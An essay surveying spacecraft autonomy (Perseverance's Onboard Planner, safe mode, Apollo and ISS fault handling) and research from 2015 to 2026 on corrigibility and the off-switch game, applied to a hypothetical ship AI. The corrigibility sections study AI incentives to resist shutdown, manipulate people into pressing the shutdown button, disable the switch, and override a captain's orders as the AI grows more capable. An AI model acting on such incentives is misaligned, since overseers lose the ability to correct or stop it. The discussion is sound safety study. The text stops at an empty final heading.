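On 5 October 2023 the Perseverance rover also began scheduling its own day, using software called the Onboard Planner. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe how the software has greatly reduced the rover's idle time. Previously, a "master sequence" sent from Earth fixed when the rover woke, warmed its motors, worked and slept. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used, on average, 28% less time and energy than predicted. A fixed schedule wasted the surplus, which matters because Perseverance uses power faster than it can generate it while awake and has to nap during the day to recharge.

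Operators now send a file of up to 100 activities. For each one they specify a priority, a range of times when it may start, and any conditions. They might require a drive to finish before the rover photographs its new surroundings, or the battery to stay above a certain charge. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and looks for a time when each one meets all its conditions. It also adds any heating needed and schedules the rover's sleep periods around the work. Heating takes longer in colder air, but two consecutive activities that use the same motors can share it.

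The planner does not move an activity it has already placed to make room for another. It may therefore miss the best schedule, but it finishes quickly, which is important because it shares a 133 MHz processor with about 90 software tasks, by JPL's count. Remote Agent's planner did revisit earlier choices, and preflight tests found that at about 0.5% of possible start times it would run out of time before producing a plan.

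A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and adjusts it. If a drive ends 40 minutes early, for example, the controller can start the next activity sooner, provided that activity's conditions allow it, or the rover can sleep to save energy. If a motor is colder than expected, the controller extends the heating and delays the activity. If the delay grows too long, the controller drops the activity and the planner draws up a new schedule, which may include it later. The planner doesn't move activities that are about to start, because their start times could pass while it was still calculating.

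The planner's first version mostly saved energy for later days, but about a fifth of that energy was wasted because of limits on how far the battery could charge. Operators can now add optional activities that run only if there is energy to spare. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, found that 96% of these ran successfully over more than 300 Martian days, adding about 7.7% to the work the operators had directly requested. He thinks the planner helps even more by avoiding days when the rover only recharges, so that a sequence of work spread over many days finishes sooner. Some measurements have also improved. For example, SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, works best at a certain temperature, which the old, cautious heating often exceeded.

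Chien (2026), in a later talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by December 2025 the software had been used for over 400 plans, 700 Martian days and 12,000 activities, with the schedule changing 16 times a day on average. The software was running a three-day plan when the rover collected its most promising sample, from a rock with possible signs of ancient life.

The Onboard Planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). This gain is hard to measure because the rover cannot repeat the same days under the old method, and the terrain and season change as it travels. Simulations partly solve this problem. Before the planner took over, engineers modelled how far the rover would have driven on days 385 to 410 of the mission with the planner in control.

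The 10% gain is also much smaller than the 80% speed-up in Stahl's field test. The settings were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the division of work between people and software probably explains some of the gap. The test rover drafted its plans from overall goals, whereas Perseverance's planner only arranges activities that people have already chosen. When Perseverance finishes early, it still has to wait for people to interpret the results and decide what to do next. The software is better than people at timing, heating and managing the battery because it uses the rover's current state, which they have to guess a day ahead.

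Giving the software this much freedom took years of preparation, starting with its development in 2016. Parjan and Gaines report that the test team found and resolved 57 anomalies in the first version, including several critical ones in heating control. The team resolved some of them by giving operators a new rule instead of changing the code. The rover then ran the planner in three trials on Mars in mid-2023, and more than 150 staff took a course in it before it went into regular use.

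The developers also gave up some performance to keep the planner understandable. Chien says they replaced one calculation with a lookup table to guarantee it would finish, and left out a cleverer way of timing the schedule changes because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity. The scheduler on the ground uses the same core method as the one on Mars, so operators can preview what the rover may do. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a tool called Crosscheck that shows them why an activity did not fit. This approach is close to Bainbridge's advice that a computer should use methods its operators can understand, which is easier to apply to a scheduler than it would be to a strong AI.

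People control the aims of Perseverance's work by requesting and ranking every activity. They approve the plan as a whole but not the 16 changes a day that the rover makes to it, which puts the rescheduling at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They can replace the plan at the next radio contact, correct the software, or return to timed commands. By September 2025, no anomaly had forced them to return to timed commands.

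### Safe mode

A robotic craft in serious trouble can usually enter safe mode. It stops its normal work, shuts down all non-essential systems, turns its antenna towards Earth and its solar panels, if it has any, towards the Sun, and waits. Deep Space 1 did this on 6 May 1999, eleven days before Remote Agent took over, because of an anomaly unrelated to the experiment. Nayak and colleagues report that full recovery took about a week. The delay used up much of the experiment's scheduled time but did the probe no lasting harm.

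Safe mode works by lengthening the time to effect, $T$. A fault that would ruin an active craft in minutes may be harmless for weeks once the craft is idle, so a 40-minute round-trip signal delay hardly matters. Ground controllers' ability to correct or replace the software is then very valuable, because they do not have to rush.

A crewed ship cannot shut down nearly as much. Each astronaut breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, roughly half a cubic metre of gas. If the equipment that removes it stopped in a cabin with 10 cubic metres of air per person, the concentration would reach 3% in about 13 hours, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness. Deep Space 1's recovery took more than ten times as long. A safe mode for a crewed ship would have to control the air, pressure and temperature, preferably with simple equipment that does not depend on the ship AI, like the emergency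 boards that keep Bowman alive in the draft of *2001*.

Engine burns are another difficulty. When Remote Agent froze with the engine on, its operators had hours to investigate, because an ion engine changes the speed of a probe like Deep Space 1 by less than a metre per second in an hour. A ship with conventional engines has to fire them hard at the right moment to brake into orbit around Mars. If its software froze halfway through, the ship could miss its orbit before mission control heard of the fault. Robotic craft face moments like this too. Stahl describes how software alone commanded NASA's DART probe throughout its final approach to the asteroid it deliberately struck in 2022. But a miss would have meant losing a spacecraft and an experiment, and NASA could accept that risk more easily than the same risk to a crew.

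Controllers have also managed without the planner when contact was poor. In November 2023, they put Perseverance back on timed commands for about three weeks because the Sun came between Earth and Mars and disrupted the radio link. This was probably sensible because a parked rover gains little from changing its schedule, and controllers could not have corrected a mistake quickly. A crew near Mars would lose contact for about as long and would need a working ship AI most during those weeks.

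## Theories of correcting a more capable machine, 2015–2026

Controllers could stop Remote Agent with one command because the program had neither the means nor a reason to resist. A strong ship AI might have both. Since 2015, computer scientists and philosophers have studied whether people could still correct such an AI, mostly by analyzing very simple mathematical models.

### Why a goal is a reason to stay on

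Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite a default incentive to resist.

That incentive comes from the goal itself and does not require a fear of death like the one Clarke gave HAL. Suppose a ship AI's only goal is to deliver its cargo to Mars as early as possible. If the crew shuts it down, the cargo will probably arrive later, so plans in which the AI stays on score better. The AI has the same kind of incentive to keep its goal unchanged. If the crew wants fuel reserves to count as well, the AI will judge that change by its present goal, under which saving fuel and arriving late is worse. Even if it knows that its designers meant to include fuel, it will still judge the change this way, because its goal is to deliver the cargo early, not to do what they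 meant.

Soares and colleagues want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it would tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter or stop it. A corrigible AI would not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also repair broken safety devices, or at least report them, and make sure that any new systems it built were corrigible too.

An AI that gains by misleading the crew has a reason to look for methods that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception, even if it is penalised for lying, blocking the shutdown switch and so on. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fitting a refrigerating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They want a design that gives the AI no reason to look for such methods.

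### Making the machine indifferent

To make the problem manageable, they reduce it to a button. The AI takes an action, the programmers press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. They set five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
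5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down fails the second or the third requirement. If the reward is less than the AI expects to earn by carrying on, the AI gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If the reward is more, the AI gains by getting the button pressed, and if it couldn't reach the button, it might do something alarming to make somebody else press it. Even a reward exactly equal to what the AI expects to earn stops being equal as soon as the AI's prospects change.

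Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way around this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal, and pointed out that the AI would simply have to get control of the detonator or the person first. He proposed making the AI indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues test, the AI receives a compensation $f$ on top of its shutdown reward, recalculated for each first action $a$ it might take:

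$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

Here $U_N$ is the AI's score on its normal goal, $U_S$ is its score for shutting down properly, and $E$ is the expected value. The compensation makes the two cases worth the same. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button, but it won't sacrifice any value, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

But the compensation also cancels out losses the AI ought to care about. Suppose the ship AI is writing software for a team of repair robots, and making them obey the off switch would take an extra hour. The shutdown score would be very low if the robots kept running after being switched off, but the compensation cancels that out, so the AI skips the extra work and breaks the fourth requirement.

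The other failure is that an indifferent AI chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the AI on heads and nothing on tails. If the AI just watches the coin, the expected value is 5. But it could also build a small arm that presses the button on tails, so that the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Because the AI assumes the button will stay unpressed, it calculates that the arm raises the expected value to 10, and builds it. A ship AI with this flaw might arrange to be shut down whenever an engine burn went badly, which is when the crew would need it most.

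"Corrigibility" (2015) notes that even "shut down" is hard to define. An AI in charge of heavy machinery on a building site might endanger people by stopping at once. A ship's AI would face the same difficulty halfway through a braking burn. The paper leaves the problem open, but says that failure to make an AI corrigible seems reason enough to abandon a project.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had earlier objected that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. It looks more serious on a ship, because an AI that runs the life support could easily make the crew want it off, and because an AI that escaped control and shut itself down would leave the crew without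 an operator.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's use of the off switch as information. The AI can go ahead with an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose a ship AI proposes an engine burn. The burn is worth +10 to the crew if it turns out well and −40 if it turns out badly, and cancelling it is worth 0. The AI thinks the chance of a bad result is 0.1. If it acts alone, the expected value is

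$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 5$$

If the AI asks a captain who is always right, she approves the good burns and stops the bad ones, so the expected value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The AI gains 4 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an AI overseen by a perfectly rational person never loses by leaving the off switch enabled, and that it gains as long as it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This incentive depends on the captain being more likely to stop a bad burn than a good one. If she pressed the switch at random, the AI would have no reason to accept being stopped.

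Real captains make mistakes. Say she misjudges with probability $e$, approving a bad burn or refusing a good one equally often. Asking her is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.1 \times 40 \times e = 9 - 13e$$

This beats 5 only if $e$ is below about 0.31. Now let the AI improve its knowledge of the engine and of the crew's wishes until it can pick burns with only a 0.01 chance of harm:

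| Chance of a bad burn | AI acts alone | AI asks the captain | Asking pays if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 − 13e | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.9 − 10.3e | 0.04 |

A captain who is wrong one time in ten was well worth asking before, and now she isn't, although her judgement is as good as ever. In general, if $p$ is the chance of harm, $L$ the size of the harm and $G$ the gain from a good burn, asking beats acting alone only if

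$$e < \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)G}$$

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. So an AI that defers only because the human may know better will defer less as it comes to know more. That is an awkward property in a ship AI, since people would install a strong one precisely because it knows more than they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. With a good enough AI, the crew are in the toddler's seat.

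Designers could try to keep the AI artificially unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it more willing to wait, but it also chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes their conclusion that a useful robot needs a fine balance between its own uncertainty and the person's rationality.

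The game also assumes that the switch is the AI's only source of information about what the person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that an AI with other sources may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide. A ship AI that had listened to its captain for two years would have many such sources.

The game also attaches no penalty to asking. In the second row of the table, even a flawless captain adds only 0.4, so the AI would go ahead without her if waiting carried a penalty greater than that, for instance in extra fuel. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds such penalties to the model. The AI incurs one for asking and the human incurs one for investigating, so a correction has to be worth more than both combined. For a ship near Mars that needs an answer from Earth, the penalty for asking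 includes a 40-minute wait.

### When the AI's picture of human wishes is wrong

If the AI's estimates are right, the crew does better, by its own standards, when the AI ignores a bad order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives. If the person giving orders sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that works out what the person wants and acts on that can do better on average. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best choice.

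In the same paper, a simulated robot whose model lacked some of the things the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Suppose a ship AI knows that its captain cares about time, fuel and radiation, but cannot represent her worry that hard acceleration will hurt an injured crew member. Her orders for long, gentle burns will look like mistakes, and the AI will override them. Adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many considerations rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, during which the robot obeys everything and checks whether each order fits its model. If the orders often don't fit, the robot should assume that its model lacks something and keep obeying.

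*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the effect of a programming error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In its example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. One AI in ten has a sign error and counts the −50 as +54. That AI always takes the risky action and ignores the shutdown order, because no evidence about the human's wishes can change its choice. The −50 outcome happens 5% of the time, which is enough to make the arrangement worse than having no AI.

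If programmers instead hard-code the AI to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if a faulty AI can find a route on which nobody gets the chance to press the stop button, it takes that route and the losses return.

Carey's objection seems to me decisive against relying on the off-switch game alone. The AI in the game is guaranteed to defer only if it has a roughly correct idea of what the crew wants, but the crew needs the switch most when that idea is wrong. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, much as Remote Agent's shutdown relied on a separate program.

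Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that deference can fail even without errors, if each side knows something that the other does not. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code suits. The results are worth:

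| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, so she does best to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI risks a small loss on the old-style code, but the person can infer from its question that the code is new-style. The best policy has the AI sometimes act without asking, even though both are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

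Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A ship AI that reads every sensor and hears every conversation would be close to the second case. Telling the crew a bit more would not reliably make the AI defer more, since in some of the paper's examples a better-informed human makes it defer less. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring becomes optimal again. This last result may not hold for a real crew, because the human in the model understands every message at once and draws all the right conclusions from it.

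### Putting deference first

Several recent proposals make deference independent of what the AI expects to gain by it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every setting where an AI could shut itself off, tamper with its own reward or reach disasters that its reward counts as good. He therefore gives the AI five separate scores, in strict order of importance:

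1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

He weights the five scores so that no gain on the task score can make up for a loss on the other four. In a one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game, such an AI does best by always waiting for the human, no matter how much it knows or how often she is wrong. He extends the result to longer tasks and to AIs that build other AIs. If the AI learns the scores only approximately, the chance of a violation stays within a limit that shrinks as the errors get smaller.

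*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar design by different reasoning. It argues that obeying a shutdown instruction must count literally infinitely more than the task.

The burn example shows roughly how much value always asking the captain can lose. If the AI's burns carry a 0.01 chance of harm and the captain is wrong one time in five, always asking yields an average of 7.84 per burn instead of 9.5, a loss of 1.66. But if the AI is badly wrong and the true chance of harm is 0.9, acting alone yields −35 and asking yields −6.4. On these figures, the rule is worth having if there is more than about a 5% chance that the AI is this badly wrong. If the true chance of harm is only 0.1, asking gains just 1.4, and the AI would have to be wrong more than half the time to justify the rule. Strict deference is therefore easier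 to justify as protection against large errors than against small ones. These figures may also overstate the captain's accuracy, since she may be wrong more than one time in five if the AI is badly wrong and is her main source of information.

Nayebi says that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result. An AI can wait for approval and still do harm if the human approves the wrong things. His proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever her information suggests that this is better, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. The second assumption is false on a ship that cannot keep its crew alive without the AI. Such a ship would need simple backup systems for air, power and steering before the proof could apply.

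He also proves that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary AI will ever break the rules after someone has tampered with it, although auditors can check a limited number of future steps.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) rebuilds an existing goal so that the AI accepts updates to it. The new goal meets four of the five requirements from 2015. An extension deals with the remaining requirement, about successors, which utility indifference had failed to meet.

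The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that an AI should have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it would have no reason to prolong its own operation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents along these lines. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game longer. In one such game, an ordinary agent would press the button and collect more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length would press it about half the time.

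Thorstad objects that this gives up too much performance, because a longer run is often better for everyone. It would also be strange in a ship AI, which the crew presumably wants to keep running until they arrive. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that such an agent may plan as though it were certain to survive a shutdown order, even when the chance is tiny.

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as these proposals suggest. Thornley had proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that would rather stay on will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that the proof ignores the effect of asking the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could affect an AI similarly, partly because an AI that cares about people's wishes would want to comply and partly because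 the request is evidence that something is wrong.

He is arguing against the claim that AI could destroy humanity, and there the reply has some force, since an urgent warning of catastrophe is strong evidence. The reply is less reassuring about a disputed engine burn, where the AI may have good reason to think the captain is mistaken, and her request carries less weight as evidence the more the AI learns. The remaining reason to obey is respect for her wishes, which designers would have to train into the AI. *The Veto Variable* considers it plausible that training which rewards deference could produce stable corrigibility, but leaves open whether this would carry over to situations unlike those in training. A long voyage would involve many such situations. Experiments on how AI agents respond to shutdown orders have so far given mixed results.

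*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares corrigibility to a constitutional limit, under which a more capable agent accepts that people can narrow or revoke its mandate. According to the paper, it is still an open question whether this is achievable in a system capable enough to resist. The proofs of 2025 are progress on what to build, but they don't show that engineers can train a strong AI to have the ranking the proofs assume, or that anyone could check that it does.

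### Can a captain control what she cannot follow?

Even if engineers build a ship AI that waits for the captain's approval before every burn, it's unclear whether she controls anything if she can't follow its reasoning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address this question for autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person "in the loop" may have no real control, for example if they only push a button whenever a light comes on, while someone far away who acted long ago may have plenty. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

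The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how the system would behave if circumstances were different. They cite an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a ship AI might avoid risky burns only because they usually waste fuel. It would appear to share the crew's concern for safety, but would make a risky burn if that burn used little fuel.

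The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The programmers know the system's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the system. Nobody is in control in this case because neither the programmers nor the commander meet both requirements.

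A captain who can't follow the AI's reasoning could still satisfy the tracking condition, because it concerns how the AI behaves, not how well she understands it. She can test this to some extent. In a simulator, she might tell the AI that one passenger can't tolerate hard acceleration and see whether it plans a gentler burn. She might also raise the risk she is willing to accept and see whether the trip gets shorter. But she can only test cases where she would recognise a right answer, and a strong AI would be most useful in cases where she wouldn't.

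The tracing condition is harder for the captain to meet, but not impossible. It requires her to understand the system's abilities and effects, though not necessarily every step of its reasoning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners whose collision-avoidance systems act in a split second. The pilot can't check those decisions as they happen, but he has a duty to find out beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make that possible. A captain could learn from trials which kinds of burn the AI gets right and where it tends to fail. If she takes command knowing this and accepts responsibility, she plausibly meets the condition for ordinary burns. But she has no record to learn from for a fault that no one has seen before, so she may still feel responsible without understanding what she is responsible for.

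By this standard, the captain's approval of each burn is the weakest part of her control. If she always says yes, the burns are the same as if nobody had asked her, and if she sometimes says no without understanding why, she adds errors. A separate program that verified the fuel, trajectory and acceleration would help more, like the backup computer the Apollo crews had. With it, she could catch some bad burns without following the AI's reasoning. In the off-switch game's terms, this check would lower $e$, but it wouldn't help her judge whether a burn was a good idea.

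A system can meet both conditions for meaningful control and still carry out an evil order, as *Justice of Toren* did. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count, which was the problem with the autopilot in *WALL-E*.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reworks the two conditions for AI agents, systems that pursue a task through many steps of their own. It points out that an agent can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. A ship AI could carry out each day's instructions exactly as the captain intended and, over several years, use up the fuel reserve she was counting on for the return. Reviewing individual engine burns wouldn't reveal this, because each would look fine. She would have to review the plan for the whole voyage regularly, while there was still enough fuel to change it.

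## Ships too far from Earth for mission control, 2018–2026

A captain on the way to Mars would have to judge the ship AI's plans without most of the help that astronauts get today. More than 80 specialists on the ground, with over 600 years of experience between them, monitor the ISS, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. This means most of the people who oversee the station's software are on Earth. The astronauts usually cannot see the data these specialists watch, and controllers sometimes operate equipment without the crew knowing, to test a theory about a fault.

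Controllers also keep track of each other's systems. Wu, Parisi and colleagues describe in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* how a Shuttle controller responded to a sudden change in her data. She listened to other teams' voice channels for signs of trouble, warned a colleague who watched a related system, and discussed possible causes with her support staff. For a serious fault, NASA adds a team that can call in the companies that built the hardware.

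Boeing's Starliner capsule needed this kind of help in June 2024, as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* describes how its thrusters failed one after another. The commander, Butch Wilmore, took manual control after the first failure, but after the fourth he no longer had enough working thrusters to fully control the craft. Five thrusters eventually failed. Engineers on the ground recovered four of them, and Starliner docked automatically.

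### How often crews have needed experts

Wu and colleagues reviewed the records of the 11 crewed Apollo missions and found 362 anomalies, ranging from harmless to life-threatening. An engineer classed an anomaly as significant if it affected a critical system, used up an essential resource such as air, or was uncertain, meaning it had no set procedure, needed investigation and might soon do harm. Thirty-five anomalies met at least one of these conditions and needed urgent expert diagnosis. The ISS had 33 such anomalies between 2002 and 2019.

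Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023), in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, convert the station's 33 incidents into an average of 1.7 a year. During its first six years the rate was 3 to 4 a year. Other NASA counts are much higher because they measure different things:

| What NASA counted | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All Apollo anomalies | 362 | 33 per mission |
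| Apollo anomalies needing urgent expert diagnosis | 35 | 3 per mission |
| High-priority ISS anomalies | 67 or 68 | 3 to 4 a year |
| ISS anomalies needing urgent expert diagnosis | 33 | 1.7 a year |
| ISS "Class 2" alarms | 660 | 29 a year |

Vera defines a Class 2 alarm as one that requires the crew or the ground to act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage. Such an alarm is not necessarily more serious than an anomaly needing diagnosis, because it may have a well-rehearsed response, and one fault can set off dozens of alarms. The high-priority list includes problems that turned out not to be urgent. The 33 cases are the most useful for judging a ship AI because following a known procedure was not enough in them.

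The 11 Apollo missions spent about 104 days in flight altogether and had an urgent incident roughly every three days, compared with one every seven months on the ISS. Short missions with launches and Moon landings strain equipment far more than steady orbit does. A Mars ship would spend most of its time cruising, but it would also be a new design, with a landing in the middle of the mission.

### What the experts contributed

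Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice on 14 November 1969, 36.5 and 52 seconds after launch. Cabin alarms indicated that the electrical system and then the main navigation system had failed, and the data reaching mission control turned into seemingly random numbers. John Aaron, the controller responsible for electrical systems, had by chance seen the same numbers in an earlier test. They appeared when the signal conditioning equipment, which prepares sensor readings for the displays and the radio link, lost its normal power. Mission control told the crew to switch the equipment to backup power, and the readings came back at once.

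Aaron remembered the fault from a test, so he did not have to work it out from first principles. Software with a record of that test could probably have matched the numbers just as quickly, but somebody would have had to save the data and load it aboard without knowing that it would matter.

The diagnosis on Apollo 15 required more imagination. A light indicated that the main engine was receiving a command to fire, although nobody had sent one. Gary Johnson, a young electrical engineer, suspected a short circuit and worked out that the only likely place for a loose piece of metal was inside one switch, which contained a braided wire that could shed strands. The ground team designed a short test burn, which confirmed that they had isolated the fault. A program like Remote Agent's Livingstone could have made the same diagnosis only if its model of the ship had included strands of wire coming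 loose inside switches.

Wu and colleagues reconstructed six incidents in detail, including these two. In several, the teams alternated between gathering data and narrowing down the cause. On Apollo 14, the team's first workarounds crashed a simulated lunar module. Such work suits a team that can ask the crew to try something and see the result within seconds.

In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues imagined the station's 2013 cooling failure happening to a crew of four on the way to Mars. In the first half hour, the crew would face more than 30 alarms from several systems. Equipment would overheat if the pump stayed off, but if it ran with the valve stuck, the coolant could freeze a heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak. Long before any advice arrived, the crew would have to begin restarting the pump and shutting down equipment, and notice that the valve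 had not responded to commands. They would have to do this without the valve's manufacturing records, which would be on Earth.

Controllers could not take over, because they would be reluctant to command a valve using information 20 minutes old. Wu's presentation sketches how responsibilities would move to the crew as messages take longer to make the round trip. At a few seconds, the crew has to pilot the ship itself. At one to five minutes, it also makes the time-critical decisions, and at about ten minutes it manages the state of the whole ship, while the ground still helps with analysis and strategy.

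### The odds on a Mars mission

Vera puts the length of a crewed Mars mission at about three years. At 1.7 urgent incidents a year, the expected number is 5.1. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-5.1}$, or 99.4%.

Now suppose that the crew and its software solve each incident with probability $q$. The expected number of unsolved incidents is $5.1(1-q)$, and the chance of solving them all is

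$$P(\text{all solved}) = e^{-5.1(1-q)}$$

The result depends on how many incidents there are as well as on $q$. The table compares the three-year mission with one on a ship that never gets past the station's early fault rate, taken as 3.5 a year, and with the 400-day round trip that Valinia and colleagues studied:

| Chance of solving each incident | Three years at 1.7 a year | Three years at 3.5 a year | 400 days at 1.7 a year |
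|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 35% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 99.8% |

A ship AI that solved nine faults out of ten would do well in most demonstrations, but on the standard mission it would have a 40% chance of meeting at least one fault it could not solve. To have a 99% chance of solving every fault, it could fail on only about one in 500. To show with 95% confidence that an AI is that good, engineers would need it to solve about 1,500 test faults in a row. Apollo and the ISS together provide only 68 real faults, so engineers would have to invent most of the test faults.

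The calculation assumes the station's rate applies to a Mars ship. A smaller ship has fewer parts to fail, but it cannot receive spares. The chance of solving a fault may also fall during the voyage. Valinia and colleagues expect spare parts to run low, training to fade and the crew's health to suffer from weightlessness and radiation, although the crew would also get to know the ship better.

Successes are also not really independent, since one gap in an AI's knowledge could prevent it from solving several faults. Suppose that half of all voyages have an AI that solves every fault and half have one that solves 80%. The average is still 90%, but the chance that a voyage has no unsolved faults rises from 60% to 68%, because the failures all fall on voyages with the weaker AI. An unsolved fault also need not be fatal. Mir's crew did not repair the hole in Spektr during the emergency but survived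 by closing the hatch.

Engineers could also try to reduce the number of faults. Valinia and colleagues think this is worthwhile but insufficient, because better testing and sturdier parts deal only with failures that are already known. A 400-day trip would leave less time for faults, but it would need far more propellant and probably a more complicated ship. NASA's board for human risks in spaceflight gives its highest risk rating to the danger that a crew cannot cope with such faults on Mars missions, and on lunar missions longer than 30 days.

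### What NASA wants from onboard AI

NASA requires crewed ships to be able to survive without help from Earth, and in early 2026 it asked American organisations which AI tools could help. The request was for planning only, with replies due on 18 February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*. NASA wants software that can infer the cause of a fault from patchy data, estimate its own uncertainty, and predict what will fail next and when. The software should also write and check new repair procedures, and explain its findings to people under severe time pressure. It should do all this on limited computers. NASA's test systems include a power distribution system, a urine processor and a carbon dioxide scrubber.

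NASA's plans still leave decisions to the crew wherever possible. In Vera's version, onboard systems automate as much as is safe, and astronauts serve as extra sensors and flexible problem solvers. Buckland and colleagues state that AI "will not replace human creativity, critical thinking, and problem-solving", but they do not test the claim. But in 2025, Wu listed software that can solve unanticipated problems as the hardest thing NASA still needs. The 2026 request for new procedures is closer to Wu's position.

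A crew that must approve a repair procedure written by AI will depend on how the procedure is checked. An AI with a wrong model of the cooling system could write a harmful procedure and then find nothing wrong with it, so a separate program should do the checking. Wu also warns that automated systems have sometimes added to people's workload during faults, when designers had not considered how people would use the systems.

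The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) includes an appendix on AI that goes beyond what NASA requested. The appendix predicts that language models will run on computers a mission could carry, and suggests that AI agents could serve as a "virtual team" of support staff. It also warns that a system proven on Earth may count as less proven in conditions absent from its training data.

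A virtual team might know as much as 80 specialists but be worse at catching errors, because 80 copies of one model would often make the same mistake, while people with different training tend to make different ones. A few models developed separately, as Apollo's two computers were, would probably protect a crew better.

### Trials with an AI assistant

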